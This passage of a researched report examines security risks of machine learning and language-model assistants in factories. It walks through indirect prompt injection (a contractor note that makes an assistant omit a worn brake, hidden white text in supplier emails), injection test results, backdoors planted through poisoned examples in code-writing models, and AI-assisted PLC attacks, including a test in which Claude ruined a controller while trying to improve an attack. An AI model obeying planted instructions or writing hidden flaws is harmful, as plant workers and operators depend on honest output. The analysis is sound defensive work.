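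Other uses mostly involve paperwork. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) lists planning maintenance, comparing suppliers' offers, writing inspection reports and extracting hazard information from chemical safety data sheets.

### How prompt injection works

Suppose a factory uses an assistant to turn technicians' notes into work orders.

1. A contractor services a press and files a note. Among the usual remarks is a sentence meant for the software, telling it to leave the worn brake out of the work order.
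2. A planner asks the assistant to write this week's work orders.
3. The software joins the company's standing instructions, the planner's request and the contractor's note into one long text.
4. The language model processes that text. It cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to read, so it may follow the contractor's sentence as if the planner had written it.
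5. The work order doesn't mention the brake. The planner hasn't read the note and sees nothing wrong.

An attacker can type a malicious instruction into the assistant (*direct* prompt injection) or put it in a document that the assistant will read (*indirect* prompt injection). Neither requires gradients, a copy of the model or a break-in to the plant network. For example, a supplier can email a document that contains the instruction in white text to hide it from human readers.

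An attack on an agent can do more than produce a bad document. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that injected text can influence which software tool an agent uses, what data it passes to the tool and how it interprets the result. The agent then bases its next step on that result.

*Skill-Inject* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot among mature systems that remain vulnerable to carefully crafted prompt injections. In 2025, Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft has since fixed that flaw.

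### Three powers that are dangerous together

The Copilot attack worked because the assistant could read text from strangers, had access to secrets and could send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In a factory, the third condition should cover any action, since an agent might also order parts or change a setting.

Consider a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' offers, can look up the resin recipe and can send email. A sentence in one offer could make it email the recipe to the supplier. Taking away any one of its powers prevents this, but some risks remain:

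| Power removed | What an attacker might still achieve |
|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | Little from outside, though an insider could plant text in trusted records |
| Access to secrets | A wrong action, such as an order for the wrong part |
| Ability to act | A misleading answer, which a person might act on |

Removing an agent's access to secrets helps least if the agent can change equipment, because a saboteur doesn't need the recipe to overheat the resin vessel. Removing the agent's ability to act matters more for physical safety, for instance by sending it plant data over a one-way link.

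A company can easily give an agent all three powers by accident. Beckhoff lets customers connect CoAgent to their own knowledge bases, databases and business software through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each connection may look harmless to the person who approves it. Siemens' agent reads design files that may come from another company, and it can also change the control project. The engineer's review is therefore an important safeguard, because it can stop an instruction planted in a file from affecting the machine.

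Designers can also separate the agent's plan from the material it reads. The software fixes the list of steps using only the user's request, so a supplier's document can provide a price but can't add a step. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 78 papers, finds that this separation may make agents much less useful for complex tasks. An agent looking for the cause of a fault, for example, has to choose its next step based on what it found in the last log file.

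### A test on industrial documents

Watson and colleagues ran the most relevant test so far. They gave five language models six industrial tasks, such as writing work orders from maintenance notes or summarising safety data sheets, and planted instructions in the material. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the instruction was hidden in a document and 73.2% when it came at the end of the prompt. Success also depended on what the planted text asked for:

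| Planted instruction | Success rate, from the lowest task to the highest |
|---|---|
| Replace a true fact with a false one | 74–97% |
| Leave something out | 27–78% |
| Use a different format | 61–71% |
| Reveal information | 61–71% |
| Ignore the original instructions | 36–58% |

False facts probably worked best because a sentence correcting a price or a measurement looks like ordinary content. This also makes the result less specific to AI, since a supplier can fool a human buyer with a false figure in an offer. Watson and colleagues recommend checking facts against several sources, which would help in both cases.

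The average of 65.1% is a poor guide to any particular product. Attacks succeeded in 84% to 90% of attempts against three small, openly published models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and only 10.7% against a recent Claude Sonnet model. The Claude model still accepted 45% of the false facts. In one case it detected an attempt to change a quoted price to one cent and used the real total of $11,040. In another it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number, but repeated the number in the warning.

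A success rate of 10.7% would still be too high for a system that reads many documents from outside. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent ten documents would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.893¹⁰).

The documents in this test were synthetic, and no model could act on equipment. Published tests of prompt injection against agents in a working plant, or even on a laboratory rig, are hard to find. The weaknesses of office and coding agents suggest that plant agents could be misled too, but they don't show how often this would have physical effects.

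### Mistakes in generated PLC code

A PLC works in *scans*, often many per second. In each scan it reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. A program can therefore produce wrong outputs for a few scans and then correct ones again.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, found an error in a program written by GPT-4o. The program was meant to shift four bits along by one place, as a conveyor controller might to track which positions hold a part. Starting from 1111 and adding a 0 at the front, it should have produced 0111. Instead, it copied the new 0 into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, which gave 0000. On a conveyor, the controller would have lost track of three parts. A reset two scans later hid the mistake.

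On 301 tasks, Chen and colleagues compared generated programs with correct ones after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Among the programs that five of the models wrote directly, 157 were faulty, and checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of them. The researchers' own method generates five programs, repairs those that don't compile and picks the one that does best on tests the model wrote beforehand. It raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%.

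Correct outputs also have to suit the equipment. In *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one program for a simulated plant closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its normal range, the lift rises without the part.

GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Of the hard motion-control cases that ran, 65% broke a safety rule, such as a ban on moving without an interlock. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulator with measurements from real equipment.

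None of the four published methods tested for adding checks to code generation was consistently better than using GPT-5.5 alone. One of the resulting programs passed its *formal checks*, which analyse the code to prove that stated rules always hold, but it couldn't hand over a workpiece. The program waited for the receiver to confirm it had the workpiece before letting go, but the receiver couldn't confirm this until the program let go. The checks missed the error because the rules were based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

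### Flaws that someone plants

An attacker could also try to make a coding assistant write flawed code. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the examples shown to a model that writes robot code. When a request contains certain words, the model then writes code with a hidden flaw that activates when a particular object comes into the robot's view.

The experiment concerned robots, but some PLC assistants also rely on stored examples. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting and Rummel, 2025) describes one that retrieves relevant material before it writes code, and compiles the result in the chat window. It can run on the company's own computers, but that wouldn't help if an insider had tampered with the library it retrieves from.

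A planted flaw can stay hidden until after testing ends. For example, if a PLC runs one scan every 10 milliseconds, a flaw that opens a valve after 30 days of operation would trigger after about 259 million scans. The longest test run in Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 10,000 scans, or 100 seconds at that rate, so it would miss the flaw. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) uses formal checks to look for malicious code hidden in PLC programs without waiting for the trigger.

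| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Malformed statements, mismatched data types | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Tests of outputs | Wrong outputs in the situations tested | Brief errors between samples, untested situations |
| Plant simulation | Code that ignores how equipment responds | Effects the simulator leaves out, flaws that wait for a later trigger |
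| Formal check | Any violation of a stated rule within the modelled behaviour | Missing rules, or rules that repeat the code's mistake |

### Should a language model make safety decisions?

CISA and its partners write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. They also want points at which a person can intervene when AI changes control logic.

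Vendors and researchers mostly argue for supervised use, which is compatible with that advice. Siemens cites a shortage of automation engineers and says its agent works two to five times faster than manual methods. *SemaPLC* (2026), a coding agent that must pass several checks before it delivers a program, reports an average 45% cut in PLC development time at one company. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4o, its checks accepted 75 programs, including six that failed their tests and that an engineer would still have to find.

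An uncontrolled action on hardware can damage equipment and stop production, so *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) proposes four levels of authority for language-model agents: Chat, Code, Compile and Deploy. A plant could allow the first three and leave deployment to an engineer.

Supervision works only if the supervisor can spot mistakes, and the benefits companies seek from these products may make that harder. Honeywell says Experion Cognition can help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, but those operators are probably the least able to tell when its decisions are wrong. An engineer who receives code several times faster has less time to check each program, unless the company uses some of the time saved for review.

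The line between advice and a safety decision is also unclear. Beckhoff's assistant ranks alarms and is meant to reduce false ones, which could help an operator facing hundreds of messages. But if it ranks the alarm for a real gas leak near the bottom, the operator may respond too late.

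## How do these risks differ from those of conventional control systems?

The biggest difference is that a learned model can give a dangerous answer even when its software is intact and its inputs are genuine. Three well-documented attacks on conventional plants show that many of the other risks, including false sensor readings and weak passwords, are older than machine learning.

### Stuxnet, Triton and a German steel mill

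The Stuxnet malware attacked the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that ran uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) found in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that it altered the PLCs' code and hid the changes from the operators.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks. The first closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, which raised the pressure on their fragile rotors. The malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings beforehand, then replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens, the alarms and the plant's control program. The second attack, from 2009, was cruder. It sped the rotors up by a third for 15 minutes, and about a month later it sent commands to slow them almost to a stop and speed them up again. Any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the last normal value. Staff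 could probably have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

The damage from Stuxnet is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded from inspectors' data that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm that the plant used the motor equipment the malware targets.

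In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the office and plant networks to the safety controllers and changed the software in the controllers' memory. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that the attackers wanted the system to be unsafe while appearing normal. Instead, the attack triggered two emergency shutdowns. The FBI attributes the shutdown that exposed the attack to bugs in the malware, which the controllers detected as an anomaly. Production stopped for more than a week, according to MITRE. The operators saw the plant shut down but needed an investigation to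 find out why.

Much less is public about the steel mill. In *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says that attackers used deceptive emails to enter the office network and moved from there into the production networks. Control components and whole systems failed more and more often, until staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way. The plant suffered massive damage. The BSI says the attackers had detailed knowledge of industrial controls and production processes, but it does not say what they altered or what the operators' screens showed. Lee, Assante and Conway's case study, *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, takes its details of the incident from the same public account, so it is not independent confirmation.

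None of the three attacks is known to have involved machine learning.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

The PLC on the resin vessel opens the cooling valve to 40% at 80 °C and adds 5 percentage points for every degree above that. An engineer can work out from this rule that the valve will be fully open at 92 °C. If someone changes the 5 to a 1, a comparison with the approved program shows the altered number, and anyone who knows the process can see why it is dangerous.

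A neural network learns its rules from data rather than having engineers write them. Even a small network can have thousands of parameters, and an engineer could not point to the one that represents a leak. Comparing the model file with an approved copy still reveals tampering, but it doesn't show what the change does or whether the approved copy was right. CISA and its partners warn that this lack of explainability makes errors hard to diagnose and correct, and can lengthen recovery.

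The contrast is weaker for simple models, such as the linear soft sensor with its four numbers, and for very large control programs, which few engineers can read in full.

### Patching and retraining

A software flaw is usually in a specific part of the code. In June 2018, for example, Schneider Electric released a new version that fixed the flaw in its safety controllers, which Triton had attacked. Customers who installed it no longer had that flaw, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

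An evasion attack has no faulty line to correct. A model that separates healthy bearings from worn ones has to draw a boundary somewhere, and an attacker can push readings across it. Retraining may simply put the boundary in a different place. Take the toy bearing model, which multiplies vibration by 2 and temperature rise by 0.1, and its worn bearing at 4 mm/s and 30 °C. Suppose the factory trains the model on the attack that lowers the vibration reading and gets a new one with the same threshold of 10:

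score = 1 × vibration + 0.25 × temperature rise

| Model | Change in vibration alone that hides the fault | Change in temperature alone that hides the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 mm/s | −10 °C |
| Retrained | −1.5 mm/s | −6 °C |

The old attack now fails, but the temperature sensor has become an easier target.

Similarly, in the benchmark on the simulated chemical plant, training a network against one strength of attack left it vulnerable to others. Broader training helped but more than doubled the error rate in normal operation, a side effect that software patches seldom have.

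### Malicious code and valid inputs

Stuxnet and Triton both left files and altered code for investigators to find, but that doesn't make such attacks easy to spot. When someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a virus-checking website in 2007, no antivirus company understood it. According to Langner, it looked much like an ordinary project file for the controllers. A later version attracted attention in 2010 largely because it contained so many techniques for breaking into Windows.

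If the shell supplier marks a cracked part so that the inspection model passes it, there is no malware to find. The camera takes an accurate picture, the usual computer sends it in the usual format, and the model file is unchanged.

Conventional inspection has blind spots too. If a factory rejects lighters that weigh too little, a supplier can add plastic to the bad ones so they pass. But an engineer knows in advance that a scale can't detect cracks and can add another check, whereas nobody can list all the marks that would make a neural network miss a crack.

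### Testing against a specification and testing on samples

The safety instrumented system on the resin vessel has to act at 110 °C. An engineer can feed it signals for 109 °C and 111 °C and confirm that it responds only to the second. Because the written rule contains a single limit, these two results are good evidence of how the system will respond at every other temperature.

The lighter maker has no comparable specification for a crack, because nobody could describe every crack in terms of pixels. That is partly why it uses machine learning, and why it tests the model on samples. If the model catches all 3,000 cracked lighters in a sample, the company can be about 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, since a model that missed 1 in 1,000 would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

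That figure applies to cracked lighters drawn at random from the same supply, while an attacker looks for the exceptions. Testing every possible input is impossible in practice, because even if each of 52 sensors could show only ten values, there would be 10⁵² combinations.

Engineers can state what a conventional control program should do and use formal checks to look for violations. They have no precise statement to check a machine learning model against when its task is to "recognise any crack". Engineers can't test every situation for either a model or a large control program. Stuxnet's first attack, for example, started only under a rare combination of process conditions, so an infected controller could have passed an ordinary test.

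### Restoring a good version

After the Triton malware attack, the plant could go back to a trustworthy version of the controllers' built-in software. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, found that the malware altered only the running copy in memory, and the permanent copy could not be changed. The plant still had to keep the attackers out, and the FBI reports that they got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

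Suppose the lighter maker discovers in June that its model accepts lighters with a certain kind of crack. It has a validly signed backup from each month since January, but the poisoning could have started in any of those months. If the company has examples of the crack, it can test every version on them and find the first that misses it. If it only suspects a backdoor and doesn't know the trigger, all six versions may pass its tests. Restoring the January version is also risky, because it may not have been trained on the red shells that arrived in March.

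Operators of conventional plants also lose track of program versions, and their backups may contain malware. But engineers can compare two versions of a program line by line and ask who made each change, whereas retraining a neural network can change every parameter even when no one has tampered with it.

### Secrets in files and in behaviour

Even a conventional controller reveals something through its behaviour. Anyone who sees the resin vessel's valve position at two temperatures can work out the controller's rule.

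A trained model may reveal facts about its training data to anyone who can query it, whereas a PLC's program contains no information about the batches it has controlled. A company therefore has to treat the model's answers as a possible leak, which is rarely necessary for a PLC's outputs, such as the position of a valve.

### What IEC 62443 covers

IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial automation security, sets requirements for plant owners, equipment suppliers and service firms. Engineers divide a plant into *zones*, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and control the *conduits* through which data passes between them. They then choose a target security level for each zone, from 1 for protection against accidental misuse to 4 for protection against well-funded attackers who understand automation.

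Dividing a network into zones and conduits is suited to defending against attacks like Triton, which crossed several networks to reach the safety controllers. Schneider Electric's recommendations, which ICS-CERT repeats, include using zones and conduits to put safety systems on isolated networks.

The shell supplier doesn't cross any conduit, because the marked shells arrive by lorry. A draft definition that Belliardi (2026) presented at a US workshop on standards for AI in manufacturing describes security as freedom from unauthorised access and from unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss. The supplier has not gained access to the lighter factory's system or changed anything in it. The labelling firm that marks cracked lighters as good changes data, but with permission. A plant could meet every technical requirement for logins, encryption and updates and still not know how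 many marked shells its camera would pass.

The standard helps if an intruder poisons the data by altering readings in the historian, since that is an unauthorised change. It also requires a risk assessment, in which a careful engineer could include a manipulated scene, but it provides no way to measure the model's resistance to one.

IEC (2025) published guidance on applying the series to networked industrial devices, and its committee is revising other parts to account for emerging technologies.

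### Why attackers break failure-rate calculations

Functional safety relies heavily on the rates at which parts fail at random. Suppose the resin vessel overheats dangerously once every ten years, and its safety instrumented system fails on 1 in 100 occasions when it has to act. If the two failures are independent, the expected number of accidents per year is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000 years.

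An attacker can disable a safety system and disturb the process it protects at the same time. ICS-CERT points out that Triton, malware that targets safety systems, would do nothing catastrophic by itself, because a safety system doesn't control the process. Engineers can't estimate from the plant's maintenance records how often someone will try such a combined attack.

Adding a second model can create false confidence. If two camera models each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters and their errors are independent, both will miss the person once in a million encounters. But a printed patch can fool both at once, and buying the models from different suppliers may not prevent this. In robot experiments, a patch designed on one model also severely disrupted four others.

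A machine learning model with fixed parameters normally makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same picture, whereas a relay can fail randomly, working today and failing tomorrow under the same conditions. The model's error rate therefore depends on which pictures it receives, and an attacker can choose them.

Normal failures can also hide sabotage. Albright and colleagues report that up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges broke in an ordinary year. With 8,692 installed at the peak, that would be up to about 870 a year. The loss of about 1,000 in a short time stood out, but a slower attack might have looked like normal breakage.

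Methods for handling random faults still have some value against attackers. The safety controllers' self-checks detected Triton's bugs and shut the plant down, although ICS-CERT warned that a version without the bugs might exist. Functional-safety standards also address design mistakes, mainly through strict development procedures, and Belliardi says hazard analysis must include cybersecurity throughout the life of a safety system. However, a failure rate should not be used as an estimate of what an attacker can do.

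### The case for continuity

Most of these risks are arguably familiar from control systems that predate machine learning. In the plant that Stuxnet attacked, simple fixed rules did not protect against bad data. During the first attack, the plant's original program kept running and received the replayed readings. Langner also thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed the pressure sensors' calibration so that dangerous pressure looked normal and the relief valves stayed shut.

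Plants also remain vulnerable to conventional attacks. The old equipment, missing updates and weak authentication that Chigullapally and colleagues describe probably put more factories at risk than attacks on models do, because few manufacturers use AI in production. CISA and its partners say that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems.

Conventional control systems can also have weaknesses that their owners cannot yet repair. Chigullapally and colleagues cite Triton as an example of what attackers can do with unpatched flaws, but faster updating would not have prevented that attack because Schneider Electric released its fix about ten months after the August 2017 shutdown.

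The argument that machine learning carries much the same risks as conventional control systems is strongest when the attacker has already broken into the plant network. It is weaker for the shell supplier, who does not need to break in.

### Differences of kind and of degree

One way to separate machine learning risks from conventional ones is to consider a plant that is secure by conventional standards, with no intruder, accurate sensors and unaltered software. If machine learning still exposes the plant to a problem that a conventional controller wouldn't have, that problem is a different kind of risk.

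| Difference | Kind or degree? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written or learned behaviour | Kind, for neural networks | Nobody can read the rule or list its blind spots |
| Patching or retraining | Degree | Some conventional weaknesses also lack a clean fix |
| Malicious code or valid-looking inputs | Degree for false readings, kind for a manipulated scene | Stuxnet's replayed readings looked valid too, but a marked part needs no false reading |
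| Testing | Kind where no specification exists | More samples don't cover inputs that an attacker searches for |
| Restoring | Degree | Conventional backups can also be bad, but their changes are easier to trace |
| Secrets | Kind for traces of training data | A conventional program doesn't learn from the batches it controls |

The risks depend as much on the particular model as on whether the system uses machine learning. A linear soft sensor with four readable coefficients poses much the same risks as any other formula in a PLC, except that its coefficients reveal information about past batches. A camera model with millions of parameters, retrained every month on parts from outside suppliers, differs from conventional control systems in all the ways listed in the table.

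## Have such attacks happened, and would an intruder bother with the model?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an attack on a machine learning model in a factory. People have attacked models elsewhere, often to commit fraud, and hackers now use AI to attack industrial equipment. An intruder who controls a plant's network usually has simpler ways to cause damage than misleading a model, but misleading the model may be the only option for someone who cannot get into the network.

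### What the incident catalogues contain

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 68 case studies in its July 2026 release. Only 18 are incidents, and the other 50 are exercises, mostly by security researchers and companies' own testers. None targeted a factory or a model that controls a plant.

Some of the 18 incidents weren't attacks on a model at all. In two, malware used a language-model service to relay or write its commands. In another, hackers took over exposed computers that companies used for AI work. Six of the rest have a fairly close counterpart in a factory:

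| Incident | What the attackers did | Factory counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Tax fraud in Shanghai, from 2018 | Hijacked a phone's camera to fool face recognition | Altering images between the camera and the computer |
| Benefit fraud in California, 2020–2021 | Wore the same wig in a forged licence photo and a selfie | Disguising a faulty part |
| Phishing websites, 2022 | Edited company logos by hand to get past an image model | Marking a faulty part |
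| PyTorch, December 2022 | Uploaded malware under the name of a component of this software for building models | Infecting the integrator's computers |
| Hugging Face, reported 2025 | Published model files that contained malware | Supplying a corrupted pretrained model |
| Claude, reported 2026 | Copied the model's abilities with about 16 million queries, according to its developer, Anthropic | Copying a cloud inspection model |

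In both frauds, the thieves had to get past a model to get the money. The Shanghai pair collected $77 million, and the man in California collected at least $3.4 million.

The case closest to physical equipment is a 2025 demonstration in which the security company SafeBreach hid instructions in calendar invitations, causing Google's Gemini assistant to operate the lights, windows and boiler of a connected home. An incident recorded by the OECD, *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), involved industrial equipment, but AI was the attacker's tool, not the target.

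### Why silence is weak evidence

An attack on a factory's model becomes public only if someone notices that the model went wrong, works out that somebody caused it, and reports it. If the inspection model starts passing cracked lighters, engineers will first suspect a dirty lens, a new batch of plastic or ordinary drift. They may then retrain the model, which would destroy the evidence. A company that does discover an attack has little to gain from telling its customers.

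If victims notice half of all attacks, recognise a tenth of those as deliberate and publish a fifth of those they recognise, each attack has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1% chance of becoming public. These rates are guesses. With 50 independent attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, and with 300 it would be about 5%. On these figures, the lack of public reports is good evidence that there haven't been hundreds of attacks, but almost no evidence that there haven't been a few dozen.

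Reporting channels are also new and not aimed at factories. MITRE launched its website for sharing AI incidents only in September 2024, according to its *Threat informed defense to secure AI* (2024). None of the organisations credited in ATLAS with reporting an incident is a manufacturer. Most are security firms and software companies, which look for attacks as part of their business.

If an attack wrecked equipment or stopped a plant, the owner would investigate, so the absence of reports is stronger evidence that such attacks haven't happened. But the first investigation can miss the cause. The Triton malware had already shut down its target plant once before the shutdown that led to its discovery.

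There have also been few targets, since most manufacturers don't use AI in production. Attackers may have ignored factory models for that reason, and if so, their past lack of interest is weak evidence that they will stay uninterested.

### Attacks that use AI

Hackers used AI against ordinary industrial targets several times in 2026. In January, an intruder who relied heavily on AI tools broke into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The security firm Dragos investigated, and SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the firm's findings.

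The most direct warning for factories is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory published on 19 August by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. Hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for a widely used family of Siemens controllers and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. Critical manufacturing and chemicals were among the sectors they targeted most. The agencies say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time such work requires.

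The agencies believe the hackers were exploring plants and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

Less than two weeks later, researchers at the security firm Forescout published a test of a frontier model. They had already written an attack that took control of one industrial controller, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first version they tried, could crash the second controller but not take control of it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. The work took eight hours in total. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*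 describes the work as a series of interactive sessions between a researcher and Claude, which had access to the controller. When Claude then tried to improve the attack, it ruined the controller.

A beginner could not have repeated this, because the researchers supplied the original attack, told Claude what to focus on and steered it away from dead ends. Stronger models have since come out, so an attacker may now need less skill. An attacker using AI can also destroy equipment by accident, as the ruined controller shows.

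The latest warning is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), from 5 December. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Since at least October, hackers have used AI to automate several stages of intrusions in several critical infrastructure sectors, from finding a way in to stealing data. The FBI describes break-ins to computer systems, not attempts to mislead a model. It named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

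These attacks make conventional break-ins easier, so the defences are mostly conventional too. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) quotes Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, who thinks the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. His company sells that kind of protection, but the August advisory gives much the same advice.

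### Five weeks without cars

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems after discovering a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped, and production began to resume only in early October. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that assesses the cost of such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers that could no longer deliver to the carmaker.

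No public account of the case mentions an attack on a machine learning model. The attackers may not have needed to reach the machines on the factory floor, because a modern car plant can't build cars for long without the office systems that order parts and track vehicles. The Centre warned that its estimate could rise if the attack turned out to have seriously affected operational technology.

Attackers can also disrupt a utility by simple means. In the summer of 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states. They changed passwords and left operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Some operators briefly suspended water service, and others dealt with sewage floods.

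### The case against attacking the model

Given such results, an intruder seems to have little reason to attack a model. Someone who can write to a PLC can open a valve or change a target temperature immediately. To get the same effect through a model, the intruder must find out which readings the model uses, calculate false ones that produce the desired error, and predict how the controller, the operators and the safety system will respond. Any of these steps can fail, as they sometimes did in the poisoning experiments on the simulated chemical plant.

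An intruder with direct access can also do everything that an attack on a model would allow. The August advisory warns that hackers with access to PLCs could steal recipes, disrupt production, damage equipment, and endanger workers by tampering with interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. Stuxnet and Triton also attacked controllers without needing a model.

Even people who do attack models tend to avoid the methods that researchers study. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that researchers should therefore consider what an attack costs as well as whether it is possible. In one of their examples, the phishing websites in ATLAS, criminals changed logos by hand. This fooled the model that compares logos, but other parts of the detection system still caught the sites.

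AI tools could make gradient-based attacks easy enough for ordinary criminals, but they also make direct attacks on controllers easier, so an intruder has no obvious reason to attack the model instead.

The objection is convincing when an intruder wants to stop a plant quickly, but less so when attackers have other aims or less access. Defenders of research on these attacks offer four replies.

### Some attackers can't get into the network

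The supplier of plastic shells can't command the lighter factory's PLCs, so the objection doesn't apply to it. It gets paid for every shell that passes inspection, so its likely motive for cheating is much the same as that of the man with the wigs. It could probably cheat without computing gradients. After a few deliveries, it might notice that the camera misses cracks near the edge of a shell, and stop throwing those shells away. The factory could hardly tell this from carelessness.

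Attackers have already used the software supply chain, the other main route from outside. For five days in December 2022, anyone who installed a pre-release version of PyTorch on Linux could receive malware that stole files and passwords. The malicious models on Hugging Face could give an attacker remote control of the computer that opened them. But in both cases the attackers used AI software to deliver ordinary malware, not to change what a model would recognise, and they don't seem to have been targeting factories.

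This is the strongest of the four replies because it removes the objection's starting assumption. It gives more reason to worry about bad parts, purchased models and labels than about an exploding reactor.

### A misled model can hide damage

An intruder may want to cause damage for months without anyone noticing. Direct commands to a valve can set off an anomaly detector, so the intruder has a reason to fool the detector. *Baiting AI* showed on laboratory equipment that attack software can disturb a process while evading the detector.

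Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the attacker wants. In that experiment, the attack reduced throughput by about 4%. At that rate, a plant would lose 0.08 days of output if a detector exposed the attack after two days, and four days of output if it stayed hidden for 100 days. To match the output lost in a five-week stoppage like Jaguar Land Rover's, the attack would have to stay hidden for 35 / 0.04 = 875 days, or almost two and a half years.

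An extortionist wants the victim to know about the attack, so they would choose the stoppage. A foreign state or a competitor might prefer the slow loss, because the plant's owner would blame its own staff or equipment. Spoiled products could also cost far more than the lost output, especially if they reached customers.

Someone has at least experimented with fooling an AI malware detector. In 2025, the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing a prompt injection, apparently meant to make language models classify the file as harmless. The injection didn't work on the models Check Point tested, and the malware was unfinished.

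This reply therefore holds for patient attackers, who are probably rare. It also assumes that the plant has a detector good enough that an intruder would need to fool it.

### Interlocks block crude commands

An intruder might also target the model because an *interlock* often blocks dangerous direct commands, such as one to open a reactor while it is under pressure. The attacker would then need something subtler, such as a small error in the model.

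But an independent interlock responds to the state of the equipment, regardless of what caused it. In the 350 °C reactor with a trip at 370 °C, an intruder could make the soft sensor read 15 °C too low or simply raise the controller's target to 365 °C. Either change would bring the reactor to 365 °C, which the trip would allow, and the trip would still stop the reactor if it reached 370 °C. The false estimate's only advantage for the intruder is again concealment, because the operator's screen still shows 350 °C, while anyone can see a changed target.

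An intruder has more reason to attack a model if the safety interlock itself relies on it. If a camera model decides whether a person is near a press, misleading the model removes that protection, while sending commands directly to the press may not. Plants that keep learned models out of their interlocks don't have this problem.

### The model may be the prize

A thief who wants a company's know-how may want the model itself. Anthropic says that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, copied Claude's abilities by sending it 16 million queries through about 24,000 accounts. Each account sent fewer than 700 queries on average, so a per-account limit would have had to be very low to stop them.

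Claude is worth far more than a soft sensor, and few manufacturers have built a model that a competitor would go to such trouble to copy. An intruder inside the network wouldn't need queries to copy a model anyway. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 software repositories that companies had meant to keep private but left exposed to the internet. They contained over 1,000 AI models that anyone could download without a password. About 70% of the repositories also let outsiders change the contents, so an intruder could have replaced any models in them as well as stolen them.

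An intruder might well target the model, but mainly to copy the file. Protecting model files as carefully as engineering drawings prevents this more effectively than only making the models harder to fool.

### How prepared companies are

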